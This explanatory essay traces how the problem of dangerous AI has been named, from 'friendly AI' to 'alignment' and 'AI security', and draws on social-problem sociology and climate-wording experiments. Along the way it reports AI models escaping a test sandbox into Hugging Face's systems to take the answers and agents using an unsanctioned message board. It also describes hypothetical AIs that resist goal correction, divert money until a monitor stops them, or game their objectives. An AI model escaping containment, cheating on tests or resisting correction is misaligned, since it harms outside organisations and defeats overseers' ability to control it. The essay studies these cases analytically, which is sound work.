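# Names for the problem of dangerous AI, from friendly AI to AI security

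## What a name does to a public problem

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm have never settled on one name for the danger. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, used "friendly AI" for the kind of machine he hoped someone would build instead. "Existential risk", "alignment", "AI safety" and "frontier AI" came later, each with its own promoters, and the older names mostly stayed in use. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI.

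A change of name can be purely administrative, or it can alter what a government works on and whom it asks for advice. Sociologists have studied how problems are named since the 1970s, mostly in work on crime, poverty and child abuse, and their tools apply to AI with little adjustment.

### How a condition becomes a problem

For most of the twentieth century, sociologists used "social problem" to mean an undesirable condition, and they saw it as their job to say which conditions qualified. Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse rejected this view in their book *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). Schneider's *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems* explains and defends their alternative, that a social problem consists of people making claims about a "putative" condition and others responding. Sociologists call this activity claims-making, and it includes speeches, lawsuits, press conferences,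 letters of protest and boycotts.

"Putative" means supposed, and the word was provocative. Spector and Kitsuse wanted to know whether a claim about a condition caught on, and they declined to ask whether the condition existed or was as bad as people said. Miller (2018), in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*, recalls one of their examples. In the 1970s, members of the American Psychiatric Association were presented with charges that the Soviet Union was diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill and hospitalizing them. A sociologist can trace who made the charges, what evidence they offered and what the association did about them without examining any patients.

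The size of a harm doesn't explain when people start to complain about it. *The Construction of Social Problems as Buttresses of Inequalities*, by the political scientist Murray Edelman (1987), notes that segregated schools and restaurants lasted for generations in the American South before they became a "problem", while people once widely accepted that witches in league with the devil were one.

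But the method has a weakness. Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch argued in 1985 that its users quietly assume a view of the real condition while claiming to have none. Edelman's remark about segregation is a fair example, since it makes sense only if the harm was there all along. Miller treats the dispute that followed as one among people already committed to the method. It matters more here, because anyone who objects that a name for AI danger leaves something out is also assuming a view of what the danger really includes.

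### What comes with the name

Best (2015) writes in *Beyond Case Studies* that every problem "involves naming and framing". The frame is the way people present the condition as troubling, and the name determines what sort of problem it is. If campaigners get a new grievance accepted as a form of discrimination, their audience will apply their existing beliefs about what causes discrimination and how to cure it.

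The name for a problem also affects who is blamed for it and who has authority over it. In Edelman's example, psychologists, social workers and educators have a claim to deal with poverty if it is blamed on the inadequacies of individuals, while economists do if it is blamed on an economy with too few decently paid jobs. Sociologists say that a group "owns" a problem once the public accepts that group as the authority on it. Miller, following the sociologist Donileen Loseke, describes claims-making as partly a competition for that ownership. The outcome affects jobs and budgets as well as ideas.

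People also change what a name covers. Best calls widening it "domain expansion". Once everybody agrees that child abuse is bad, it is easier to argue that some further harm to children is a form of child abuse than to start a new campaign about that harm. Advocates may plan for this, first defining the problem in terms that will win wide support and widening the definition later. Their opponents can anticipate this and warn that accepting the first definition will make it easier to win acceptance for a broader one.

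Edelman thought that perhaps the most powerful effect of talk about problems was the "immunity from notice and criticism" it gives to harms nobody has listed as problems. He argued this large claim from examples, but testing whether a name affects people takes an experiment.

### Global warming and climate change

Frank Luntz, an American pollster who had advised the Republican party, wrote a memo on how to talk about the environment. In the passage that made the memo famous, which Skeptical Science's *Climate Change* reproduces, he advised readers to say "climate change" instead of "global warming" because it was "less frightening". One focus group member said "climate change" sounded like going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale.

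Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, put the two names to a test in 2009. They asked 2,267 members of an American web panel whether the thing had been happening, and chance decided which name each person saw. Of those who read "climate change", 74.0% thought it was real, against 67.7% of those who read "global warming". Nearly all of the clear movement came from one party:

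| | "Global warming" | "Climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who thought it real | 44.0% | 60.2% |
| Democrats who thought it real | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Gap between the parties | 42.9 points | 26.2 points |

The panel did not represent the American public, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country, but random assignment makes the difference between the two groups worth taking seriously. However, the two questions also used different verbs. One group read that the world's temperature may have been "going up", and the other that it may have been "changing". Because temperature can change without rising, the second group had a weaker claim to agree to. Some of the 16-point difference among Republicans may therefore be due to the verb rather than the name.

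The result also seems at odds with Luntz's advice. He recommended "climate change" to keep people calm, yet in the experiment more Republicans agreed that the problem was real when it went by that name. Schuldt and colleagues also found that conservative think tanks mostly preferred "global warming" on their websites (9 of 12) and liberal ones "climate change" (10 of 14), the reverse of what Luntz's memo would suggest. Luntz and the experiment can both be right, because how frightening a problem sounds is separate from how easy it is to believe in, and a name that makes a danger sound milder may lead more people to accept that it exists.

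Soutter and Mottus (2020), in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, repeated the procedure in a preregistered study of 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found no significant effect of the wording. In all three countries, conservatives believed in the phenomenon less than liberals did, whichever name they read. Schuldt and other colleagues had found the American pattern again in 2015 and 2017, so the first result was probably not a fluke. Most likely, the name influenced some Americans before they had made up their minds, and the connotations of both terms have since shifted.

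### The labels for AI

The names for dangerous AI are harder to compare than two names for a warming planet.

| Label | Date | Who introduced it or brought it into use | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 2001 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | A goal |
| Existential risk | 2002 | Nick Bostrom, a philosopher | A stake |
| Alignment | 2014 | Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A relation between machine and human |
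| AI safety | About 2015 | No single author; researchers worried about extinction spread it | A field |
| Frontier AI | 2023 | AI companies and policy researchers, then the British government | A class of systems |
| AI security | 2025 | The British government, in renaming AISI | A function of the state |

The dates mark when each label took hold in this debate; the phrases "AI safety" and "AI security" are both older.

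The last column matters most because the labels name different kinds of things. Someone can work in AI safety, on the alignment of frontier AI, in order to reduce existential risk, and those four labels don't repeat one another. So when a government or a laboratory moves from one label to another, it usually changes the kind of problem under discussion. Alignment is a goal, which engineers can reach or miss. Existential risk is a stake, so people argue about how likely the loss is and how bad it would be. Frontier AI is a class of systems, which needs a rule for membership, and security is a function of the state, which needs a minister and a budget.

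The six are also a small selection. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems alone. It also explains that terms matter to lawyers because a term in a statute decides what the statute covers. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary machines soon got faster, and officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. Courts in many countries also read a legal term in its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what the experts who coined it meant.

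### Three questions for any label

What does a person assert by using the label? Whom did its promoters want to persuade? And what does it leave out or conceal?

The third question combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that a label leaves something out because its meaning does not cover it. This is true of every label, and a dictionary and a clear example are enough to show it. The other is that a label conceals something, which means that somebody chose or kept the label to hide it. Anyone who says this is accusing a person or an organisation and needs proof of that purpose.

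The best proof that a name was chosen to hide something is a document from the time in which the people choosing it give that as their reason, or a later admission by one of them. Drafts help if they show that someone struck out a plainer name for being too plain. The disappearance of a subject from an organisation's work in the same month as the name change is weaker evidence, since a new minister or a smaller budget could explain both. Showing that somebody gained from the new name proves very little, because almost any name benefits somebody.

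Luntz's memo is good evidence of why he preferred "climate change" to "global warming", but the evidence that the White House followed his advice is circumstantial. The memo gives his reason in his own words, and he stood by it in a 2006 interview, transcribed in Frontline's *Frank Luntz*, where he called "global warming" the more frightening term and "climate change" a little more benign. According to CorpWatch's *USA*, a news report on the memo, President George W. Bush used "global warming" often in his speeches in 2001 and hardly at all in 2002, the year to which the report dates the memo. But Luntz told Frontline that he had never worked for that administration and had written most of the text in 1997 and 1998.

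The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has had "climate change" in its name since 1988, with no intent to conceal the problem. Whether a label is used to conceal a problem depends on who is using it and when.

### Four test cases

To see what a label leaves out, we need to compare different labels against the same harms. This section uses four harms, three of which are invented and simplified and one of which really happened.

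In the misuse case, a person asks a model to help make a weapon, and the model helps. It does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's goal.

In the escape case, an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) breaks out of a test and attacks an outside organisation, though nobody asked it to.

In the bias case, a company uses an AI tool to sort job applications, and the tool marks down qualified people because of their sex or race. Each of them loses one chance at a job and may never find out why.

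In the obedience case, a dictator's AI faithfully carries out every order, including orders to find and silence opponents, and has no fault that an engineer could repair.

The escape case comes from July 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks without the restrictions that normally limit such behaviour. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the models, which were supposed to have no internet access, got out of OpenAI's systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had worked out that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, and they took them. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test; in other words, they were cheating. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion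 before OpenAI got in touch.

The British Parliament also took an interest. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), mentions several agents that communicated through an unsanctioned message board. The two accounts are compatible, since many agents can run on the same model.

People immediately disagreed about what kind of event this was. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and began tightening the controls on its research systems. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke of AI safety and argued for open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders, which would also suit his company because it hosts open models. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long doubted that anyone can control advanced AI, told Kahn and Forlini that such models are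 "ultimately uncontrollable". Nineteen months after the government removed the word "safety" from its institute's name, Onwurah wrote to ask the minister what the incident meant for "the UK's AI safety framework" and whether voluntary commitments from the companies were still enough.

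## Friendly AI, 2001 to 2014

"Friendly AI", the oldest of the six labels, comes from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff hoped to build an AI that would improve its own design until it far exceeded human intelligence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a work of about 280 pages on how to make such a machine benevolent. The institute used Yudkowsky's term until it switched to "alignment" in 2014.

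### Why the capital letter

In his main text, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. In his glossary, he defined Friendliness more plainly as whatever a human would view as benevolent, and a Friendly AI as one that does what people ask as long as nobody else gets hurt. He didn't think he needed a sharper definition to begin with. He guessed that at least 95% of people would agree that an AI shouldn't exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and this agreement gave programmers something to aim at.

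The capital F marks a technical term. Yudkowsky wanted a word that described an AI's outward behaviour without specifying its internal design, so a Friendly AI need not copy the human instinct for friendship. He used both spellings when he discussed Eurisko, an early program that could modify itself. If it had suddenly become superintelligent, he wrote, nothing in its design would have made it "friendly, much less Friendly".

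### Goals and methods

Designers of a friendly AI must decide what goals it should have. They must also find a way to give it those goals and ensure it keeps them while it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky called the choice of goals "content" and thought it a very small part of the design. Most of his document is about methods.

To keep an AI's goals fixed, Yudkowsky relied on the goals themselves, because an AI that can change its goals will judge any proposed change by the ones it has now. Gandhi, for example, could have decided to become evil, but he had no reason to, because he cared about people and they would have been hurt. Yudkowsky thought locking the goals was hopeless, because the designers would already have failed if the AI ever wanted to get past the lock.

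An AI would protect a mistaken goal in the same way. If programmers gave it a slightly wrong goal and later tried to correct it, the AI could foresee that the correction would leave its present goal unfulfilled, so it would resist. Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI hold hypotheses about what Friendliness is, each with a probability, rather than ever giving it a final statement of the goal. The AI would treat the programmers' remarks as evidence about which hypothesis is right, so a correction would help it achieve what it is aiming for.

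He planned for the AI to learn from typing errors. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI can learn that what people type may differ from what they mean. Later it would learn that what people believe may differ from what is true.

Yudkowsky had no system on which to test any of this. Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) ranked three problems by theoretical difficulty. He now thought that keeping a well-specified goal stable while an AI modifies itself was relatively straightforward, choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and specifying any goal that would not accidentally kill everyone was hardest. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

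### Extrapolated volition

The 2004 essay is mainly about content. Most people who proposed a morality for machines offered a short list of principles, and Yudkowsky used algebra to show what was wrong with that. He represented everything humans care about as a sum, U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, with a term for each of 245 drives. Ten commandments would at best give the AI a rough copy of the first ten terms, and the AI would disregard the other 235. If liberty was among those, the AI might keep people from harm by restricting their freedom.

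He proposed that the AI should work out what people want by studying the people. It couldn't simply take their word for it. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A. His "volition", as Yudkowsky used the word, is box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The full procedure extends this to everybody:

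1. The AI models the minds of the people now alive, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.
3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people strongly agree. Where it cannot predict them, it leaves the options open.
4. It asks what kind of AI, if any, those people would want, and replaces itself with that.

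The condition about the people they wish they were means that the procedure corrects more than factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Extrapolated far enough, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so the AI would not count the murder among his wishes.

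Agreement here depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky had doubts about these weighting rules within two days of writing them down, and he left both the rules and the doubts in the essay.

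Critics on Yudkowsky's mailing list asked what would happen if most people turned out to be nasty. He conceded it was a real possibility that, if only a fifth of humanity cared about kindness, the other four fifths would vote to disenfranchise them. But he refused to write a bill of rights into the first version. He argued that if he could do so, programmers from al-Qaeda could too, and he expected at least three of any ten rights he wrote to be wrong. He preferred a "Last Judge", a person who would review the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

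The programmers still decide whose minds to include and how far to extrapolate them. Yudkowsky acknowledged this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." There may also be no answer for the procedure to find. In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, an online discussion of the confusion around the term, one participant imagined that only something like extrapolated volition could make a superintelligence beneficial, and that nobody ever managed to make sense of combining human values. Friendly AI would then be impossible. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to fail visibly and shut down in such a case, which is safe in itself but doesn't stop a less careful team.

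### The claim and its audience

People who called for Friendly AI asserted that benevolence does not come with intelligence and has to be designed in. Yudkowsky had once believed the opposite. He recalled in 2004 that at sixteen he thought he only had to create a powerful self-improving process and send it on its way, and that he did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

Yudkowsky argued from evolutionary biology. Kindness in humans depends on many interacting parts that evolved over millions of years, and he thought it would no more appear in source code by itself than a pizza would grow on a palm tree. He thought the same of selfishness and resentment. In 2001 he mostly used the point to reassure people who feared a robot rebellion, asking where an AI's rebellious goals would come from. By 2004 he was using it to warn that an AI with no feelings about humans either way could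 still destroy them while pursuing something else.

The argument applies less well to today's systems. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of both kindness and spite, so the models can acquire human traits that no one designed. But that doesn't ensure that the kind traits will prevail.

The first audience was transhumanists, people who hope technology will overcome humanity's biological limits. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction on the futurist website KurzweilAI.net, cited the machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of "unFriendly" AI. Yudkowsky's longer document recommended science fiction novels and included praise from K. Eric Drexler, chairman of the Foresight Institute and a well-known writer on nanotechnology.

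Donors were another audience. Yudkowsky argued that regulators would probably enforce unworkable rules and that a ban would give the lead to whoever ignored it. He thought the best policy was to pick the technology one liked and speed it up, for instance by supporting the Singularity Institute. This conclusion favored the Institute, a charity that needed money, but his doubts about enforcing a worldwide ban don't depend on who benefits.

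He also wrote for programmers who might build such a system before he did. He advised any company that seriously thought its AI might surpass humans to add each structural safeguard one stage before the AI needed it, and to teach the AI the tenth of the moral content that provided nine tenths of the benefit. The institute hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who could sign non-disclosure agreements and advise rival projects.

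Some of those programmers did answer. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, set out a different approach with roughly the same aim. Yudkowsky's draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes used Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which an AI learns from rewards, with one particular algorithm.

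### What the word left out

Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained why the institute dropped the term. MIRI had always used "Friendly AI research" to mean the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. But the emphasis on friendliness made the work sound as if it were only about loading the right values into a machine, and MIRI wanted a more neutral name.

The early documents support his account of what the institute meant. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Creating Friendly AI* describes the 2001 text as being about how to design goal systems, not which goals to put in them. In 2004 Yudkowsky was so tired of debates about which goals to choose that he set a price on them. Anyone who wanted to speculate on his mailing list about what extrapolated humanity would choose had to donate to the institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or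 $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity, the moment when minds smarter than humans arrive.

Outsiders tended to hear the narrower meaning. Goertzel, who had praised the 2001 document, described it as an approach to instilling morality in machines. A January 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which explains friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans". The word may not have been the only cause, though. Yudkowsky thought people argued about morality because it was easy and fun, and they might have done so under any name. There is also no sign that he was concealing anything, since he repeatedly told his readers that the methods mattered more.

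Another complaint is that "friendly" suggests a companion. Some readers thought of a user-friendly interface, and others objected that the plan had nothing to do with friendship or mutual benefit. Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* answers that a Friendly AI need not be personable, fun to be with, or even sentient. A term that needs that much explaining will mislead most people who see it without the explanation.

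Some people still prefer "friendly AI" to the later terms, with good reason. They argue that no human is safe for an ant, because the difference in power is too great, and that it hardly matters how well the human's goals line up with the ant's. In their view, the ant needs a human who is friendly to ants. "Friendly" describes a lasting will to do good, which a machine could lack and still be "safe" or "aligned".

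This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted to build. He wrote that Friendliness should be what the AI wants to do, and that he hoped to pass on his own altruism. But his formal definition requires only behaviour that people would call friendly, and a machine could behave that way for some other reason. Some defenders go further than he did and speak of a conscious choice to be kind.

### The four cases

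The term "Friendly AI" covers misuse by an AI's users. A Friendly AI does what its user asks only if nobody else gets hurt, so it would refuse to help make a weapon. Yudkowsky said less about malicious people who build their own AI. When someone asked about al-Qaeda programmers, he replied that they would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and that well-meaning university researchers with venture capital were far more likely to cause such an accident first.

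The label "unfriendly" also covers the models that broke into Hugging Face, although it wrongly suggests that they bore the company ill will. They were pursuing a test score, much as the imagined AI pursues smiley faces. In 2001 Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that no one could forcibly contain an advanced AI, and to make its goals safe enough that no one would need to.

The definition excludes the biased hiring tool because the tool makes no plans of its own, so the label does not cover the harm to someone who loses a job because of the tool's bias. Yudkowsky was open about excluding such systems. He thought that commercial systems of the time were unlikely to threaten humanity, and that a company would not want its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive that layoffs might be unFriendly.

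"Friendly" differs most from the names that replaced it in how it treats obedience. The dictator's AI works perfectly and does what its operator wants, but it is not Friendly, because it hurts people on his behalf. Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI "isn't a tool" and would accept no request from its programmers that it wouldn't accept from anyone else. His glossary entry *Friendly AI*, last updated in December 2015, adds that a "genie" which considers only short-term objectives is neither Friendly nor unFriendly, and puts a rock in the same class. Making an AI follow orders is therefore different from making it good, a distinction later writers drew between aiming an AI and choosing its target.

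The label "friendly AI" rules out an AI that obeys a dictator, but it also rules out one that obeys an elected government. Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to shut the AI down but not to steer it, and they would lose even the ability to shut it down once they set the finished AI irrevocably in motion.

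## Alignment, from 2014

By 2014 MIRI wanted a new name for its work. In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, went through a list of candidates that did not include "alignment". "Friendly AI" might suggest that the institute was building C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*. "Ethical AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities) sounded too philosophical, and "beneficial AGI" made him think of cranks who write many words and no mathematics. "High-assurance AGI" borrowed a term from software for autopilots and Mars rovers, but he doubted that anyone would believe such high assurance was possible for so capable a machine. He settled on "AGI safety" as the name he disliked least.

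Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied that he discussed these risks with parts of the British government and could never say "friendly AI" there without undermining his points. Yudkowsky defended the term because it hardly sounded like anything, and he thought a replacement should share that merit, perhaps by using Greek or Latin roots. Muehlhauser answered that Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong audience. He said technology enthusiasts gave the institute money, but it was shorter of brilliant researchers than of money, and a "whimsical home-brewed term" put those researchers off.

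### From control to alignment

Nick Bostrom had supplied another name, the "control problem", in his book *Superintelligence*, which came out that year. He meant the problem of how people could keep control of a machine much more intelligent than they are. Muehlhauser liked that the phrase made people think of containment, which sounds more feasible than building a machine that is safe without being contained. But he expected some listeners to ask what right anyone had to confine a sentient robot. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, explains the newer word by comparing AI to a rocket that engineers have to point in a particular direction. "Control" sounds more adversarial, as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it.

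Rob Bensinger of MIRI remembers that Stuart Russell disliked "control problem" too, and that Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation in 2014, before anyone used it in public. MIRI liked the term, and both the institute and Russell began to use it in print. Bensinger noted that his colleague Nate Soares had skimmed this account and said it didn't quite match his own memory.

Another account traces the name to Russell's response to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) on the website Edge. Lanier had complained that people who talked of AI as a threat to humanity were adding a layer of religion to a technical field. Russell was among the scientists whose responses Edge published, and he wrote that researchers would have to solve "the value alignment problem". In this account, Bensinger picked up the phrase from Russell, and Yudkowsky and others followed.

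The dates make the conversation a more likely source than the essay. The institute's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October. Lanier's piece, which opened the Edge debate, is dated 14 November. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) replied to some of the contributors on 18 November, and by 20 November the drafts used "aligned AI". MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished document on 23 December. If the essay was the source, the institute replaced its main technical term within six days of the debate's opening. It may have had even less time, because one reader remarked that Russell's contribution had appeared much later than the others. The drafts had also used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the switch. Russell may still have suggested the word first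 and published it afterwards.

Neither account credits Russell with inventing the name. Someone who asked him at a public event reports that he denied coining it. Shapiro and Shachter had already published a conference paper on "value alignment" in 2002, though hardly anyone cited it.

### A word with less in it

MIRI wanted a neutral word. Bensinger wrote that the institute was avoiding names like "friendly" and "normative" because they could give people the impression that its staff thought of AI as a kind of person, hated technology, or were moral philosophers. In a later exchange about terminology, he explained that he wanted a term that kept attention on engineering, so that people could work through the technical questions without feeling pressure to debate bad actors or ordinary moral philosophy. He thought "AI safety" and "beneficial AI" were poorly suited to this because people commonly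 used them to include misuse.

Bensinger helped to choose and keep the name, so his own explanation is the kind of evidence that a charge of concealment needs. But he wanted to keep some subjects from taking over a research discussion, which is different from hiding them from the public, and the institute's published definition at the time made the choice of good goals part of the problem. "Conceals" is therefore too strong, though the absence of misuse from many discussions of alignment is partly deliberate.

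### Four meanings

Russell's value alignment starts from the standard picture of a rational machine. Its designers give it a utility function U, which assigns a score to every outcome, and the machine chooses the action with the highest expected score:

Expected score of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

In an essay for Edge, Russell observed that AI researchers had worked hard on estimating probabilities and finding the best action, but had taken the utility function, U, as given. A machine can then get better at maximizing U without its decisions being any better for people. Value alignment means getting U to match what humans value.

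A small omission from U can do a lot of damage. Russell warned in his response to Lanier that if a machine controls n variables and U depends on only k of them, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, and some of those variables may be things people care about. For example, a driverless taxi ordered only to reach the airport as fast as possible will give up any amount of passenger comfort and pedestrian safety to save a second, because neither counts toward its objective.

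Since nobody can write down a complete U, Russell proposed that machines learn it by watching people. In "inverse reinforcement learning", a machine observes behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It learns what to do for someone who wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell admitted that humans are inconsistent and weak-willed, which makes their behaviour poor evidence of their values. He hoped that a machine unsure of those values and averse to risk would consult people at length before it did anything serious.

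MIRI used "alignment" for the whole problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They divide the work into three challenges: making a system that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of their open questions concern the first. They describe an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program met the test in a way no one had imagined, by turning the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

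Arbital defines alignment more broadly still, as the entire research topic of how to develop advanced AI that produces good outcomes in the real world. This even includes estimating how quickly an AI might become more capable. Bensinger includes methods for making an AI too limited to carry out a harmful plan.

Yet MIRI narrowed the word in another respect. Less than two years earlier the intended beneficiary had been humanity, but a MIRI research agenda of July 2016 used "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". Bensinger explains that AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to work out a scheme like extrapolated volition in detail, so the first job was to do the minimum that would stop other AIs from destroying the world. MIRI's favourite example became a task with no moral content, which was to use an AI to produce two strawberries that are identical down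 to the cells, without anything strange or disruptive happening on the way.

In April 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the narrowest of the research definitions, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this "intent alignment", and said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the typical bad case is an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity, for instance because it wants a lot of paperclips.

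The important word is "trying". Suppose an AI thinks its operator likes apples and buys some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano calls that AI aligned, because it was trying to get what the operator wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was. Learning that the operator prefers oranges would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He concedes that "trying" is hard to apply to a machine. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, for example, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to reproduce as much as possible.

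Rohin Shah, another researcher, defended this way of dividing the problem. He argued that an AI trying to help would make mistakes, but that these were much less likely to kill everyone than the plans of a capable AI with other goals. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, objected that some of the mistakes could be disastrous too. An AI that wanted to help could offer people wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, and so corrupt the values it was trying to serve. Under Christiano's definition this is a failure of competence, and Dai feared that researchers would therefore treat it as less urgent. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities, and regretted that he had done so in one sentence.

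Companies that sell chatbots use the word in a fourth way, often calling a model "aligned" just because it has gone through training based on human feedback. In November 2018 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a procedure for making AI systems behave as their users intend. Feedback from users trains a second system, called a "reward model", to score behaviour, and its scores then train the first system. Chatbot developers rely on similar procedures, with human raters who favour helpful and inoffensive answers.

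### One request, four verdicts

Suppose the owner of a small loan company asks an AI to write to her customers and persuade them to renew their high-interest loans. Her request is legal, she has thought about it carefully, and it is what she wants. She also knows that some customers can't afford to renew.

| What the AI does | Value alignment | MIRI's whole-problem sense | Intent alignment | Product sense |
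|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a polite, persuasive letter; people who can't afford it renew | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Tells her it won't press people who can't pay, and writes a letter that sets out the full cost | Yes | Yes, if borrowers end up better off | No | Probably not |
| Tries to divert the repayments to itself; a monitor stops it, and a fair letter goes out | No | Yes | No | Yes, if raters see only the letter |

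No two columns are the same. Russell counts the borrowers' interests among the human values that the machine should serve, while under Christiano's definition the AI answers to the owner. The last row separates MIRI's broad sense from the two definitions that concern an AI's goals, because the broad sense requires only a good outcome, even if the AI had to be prevented from spoiling it. Under MIRI's 2014 wording, however, the thieving AI would fail because it pursues no beneficial goal. One critic mocked the broad sense because an AI could want to murder everybody and still count as aligned if it couldn't get away with it. Bensinger replied that political allies are often like that. When people call Russia and China aligned, they don't mean that either cares about the other as much as about itself.

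The entries in the product column are the least certain, because each company writes its own rules about what is helpful and what is offensive. One company might train its model to refuse the owner's request and another might train its model to fulfil it, and both could call the result aligned.

### Aiming an AI and choosing its target

Critics of the word "alignment" say it conflates two tasks. One is making an AI "aimable", so that it does what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad. The other, which they suggest calling "goalcraft", is deciding which goals would lead to the best outcomes. Yudkowsky made nearly the same distinction in 2001, when he separated the content of Friendliness from the methods of achieving it.

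They argue that almost all technical work on alignment is about aiming, which is the better-defined job because a researcher can show an improvement on some measure and publish it. But many people, they say, hear "aligned" as a more sophisticated word for "good". When a laboratory announces progress on alignment, these people take it as progress toward an AI that is good for the world, although the laboratory may only have made its model more obedient. The second job, deciding what to aim at, has no common name, and in their view this is why it attracts few researchers and few people notice that it isn't being done.

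The evidence that people hear the word in both ways is thin, mainly some informal Twitter polls in which respondents split about evenly between the two meanings. But the claim hardly depends on the polls, because leading researchers' definitions already differ on this point. Specialists did know the difference. Soares and Fallenstein listed the two jobs as separate challenges and said that a reliable design is only beneficial if it is also aligned with human interests. The problem arises when people who haven't read the definitions encounter one word with both meanings.

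Bensinger, reporting Yudkowsky's view, argued against narrowing "alignment" to mean only that an AI does what some particular person wants. He feared young idealists would then conclude that serious researchers make AI useful to powerful people, and that anyone who hoped to make it good for the world should go elsewhere. He granted that the narrow meaning usefully makes clear that a well-aimed AI could still do terrible things. Aiming an AI and choosing its goals are also not entirely separate in practice. Christiano expects an aligned AI to try to find out what its operator wants and to judge when a question is important enough to interrupt with, so the AI would partly choose the goals itself.

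Christiano thinks the broad definition is much worse than the narrower one. Nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work helps it produce good outcomes. If alignment is whatever produces good outcomes, it includes the study of bias, the fair distribution of AI's benefits, and even ordinary work to make models more capable. He argued that people who define the word so broadly can't complain that its meaning has drifted when others use it for anything at all. He suggested they say "beneficial AI" instead, which already means what they want.

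Dai replied that the broad meaning came first and so had the better claim. The order is hard to establish because Arbital's entry is undated. Christiano first thought the entry was later than his own usage, then found it was older than he had supposed. But priority is a weak argument, and Christiano's point about drift holds even if Dai was right about the order. Christiano's own usage has also varied. *AI alignment topics*, his undated call for research to fund, defines alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is nearly as broad as the meaning he objects to. He said "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "alignment" at Bensinger's suggestion, and he later decided that he had misunderstood what Bensinger meant by it.

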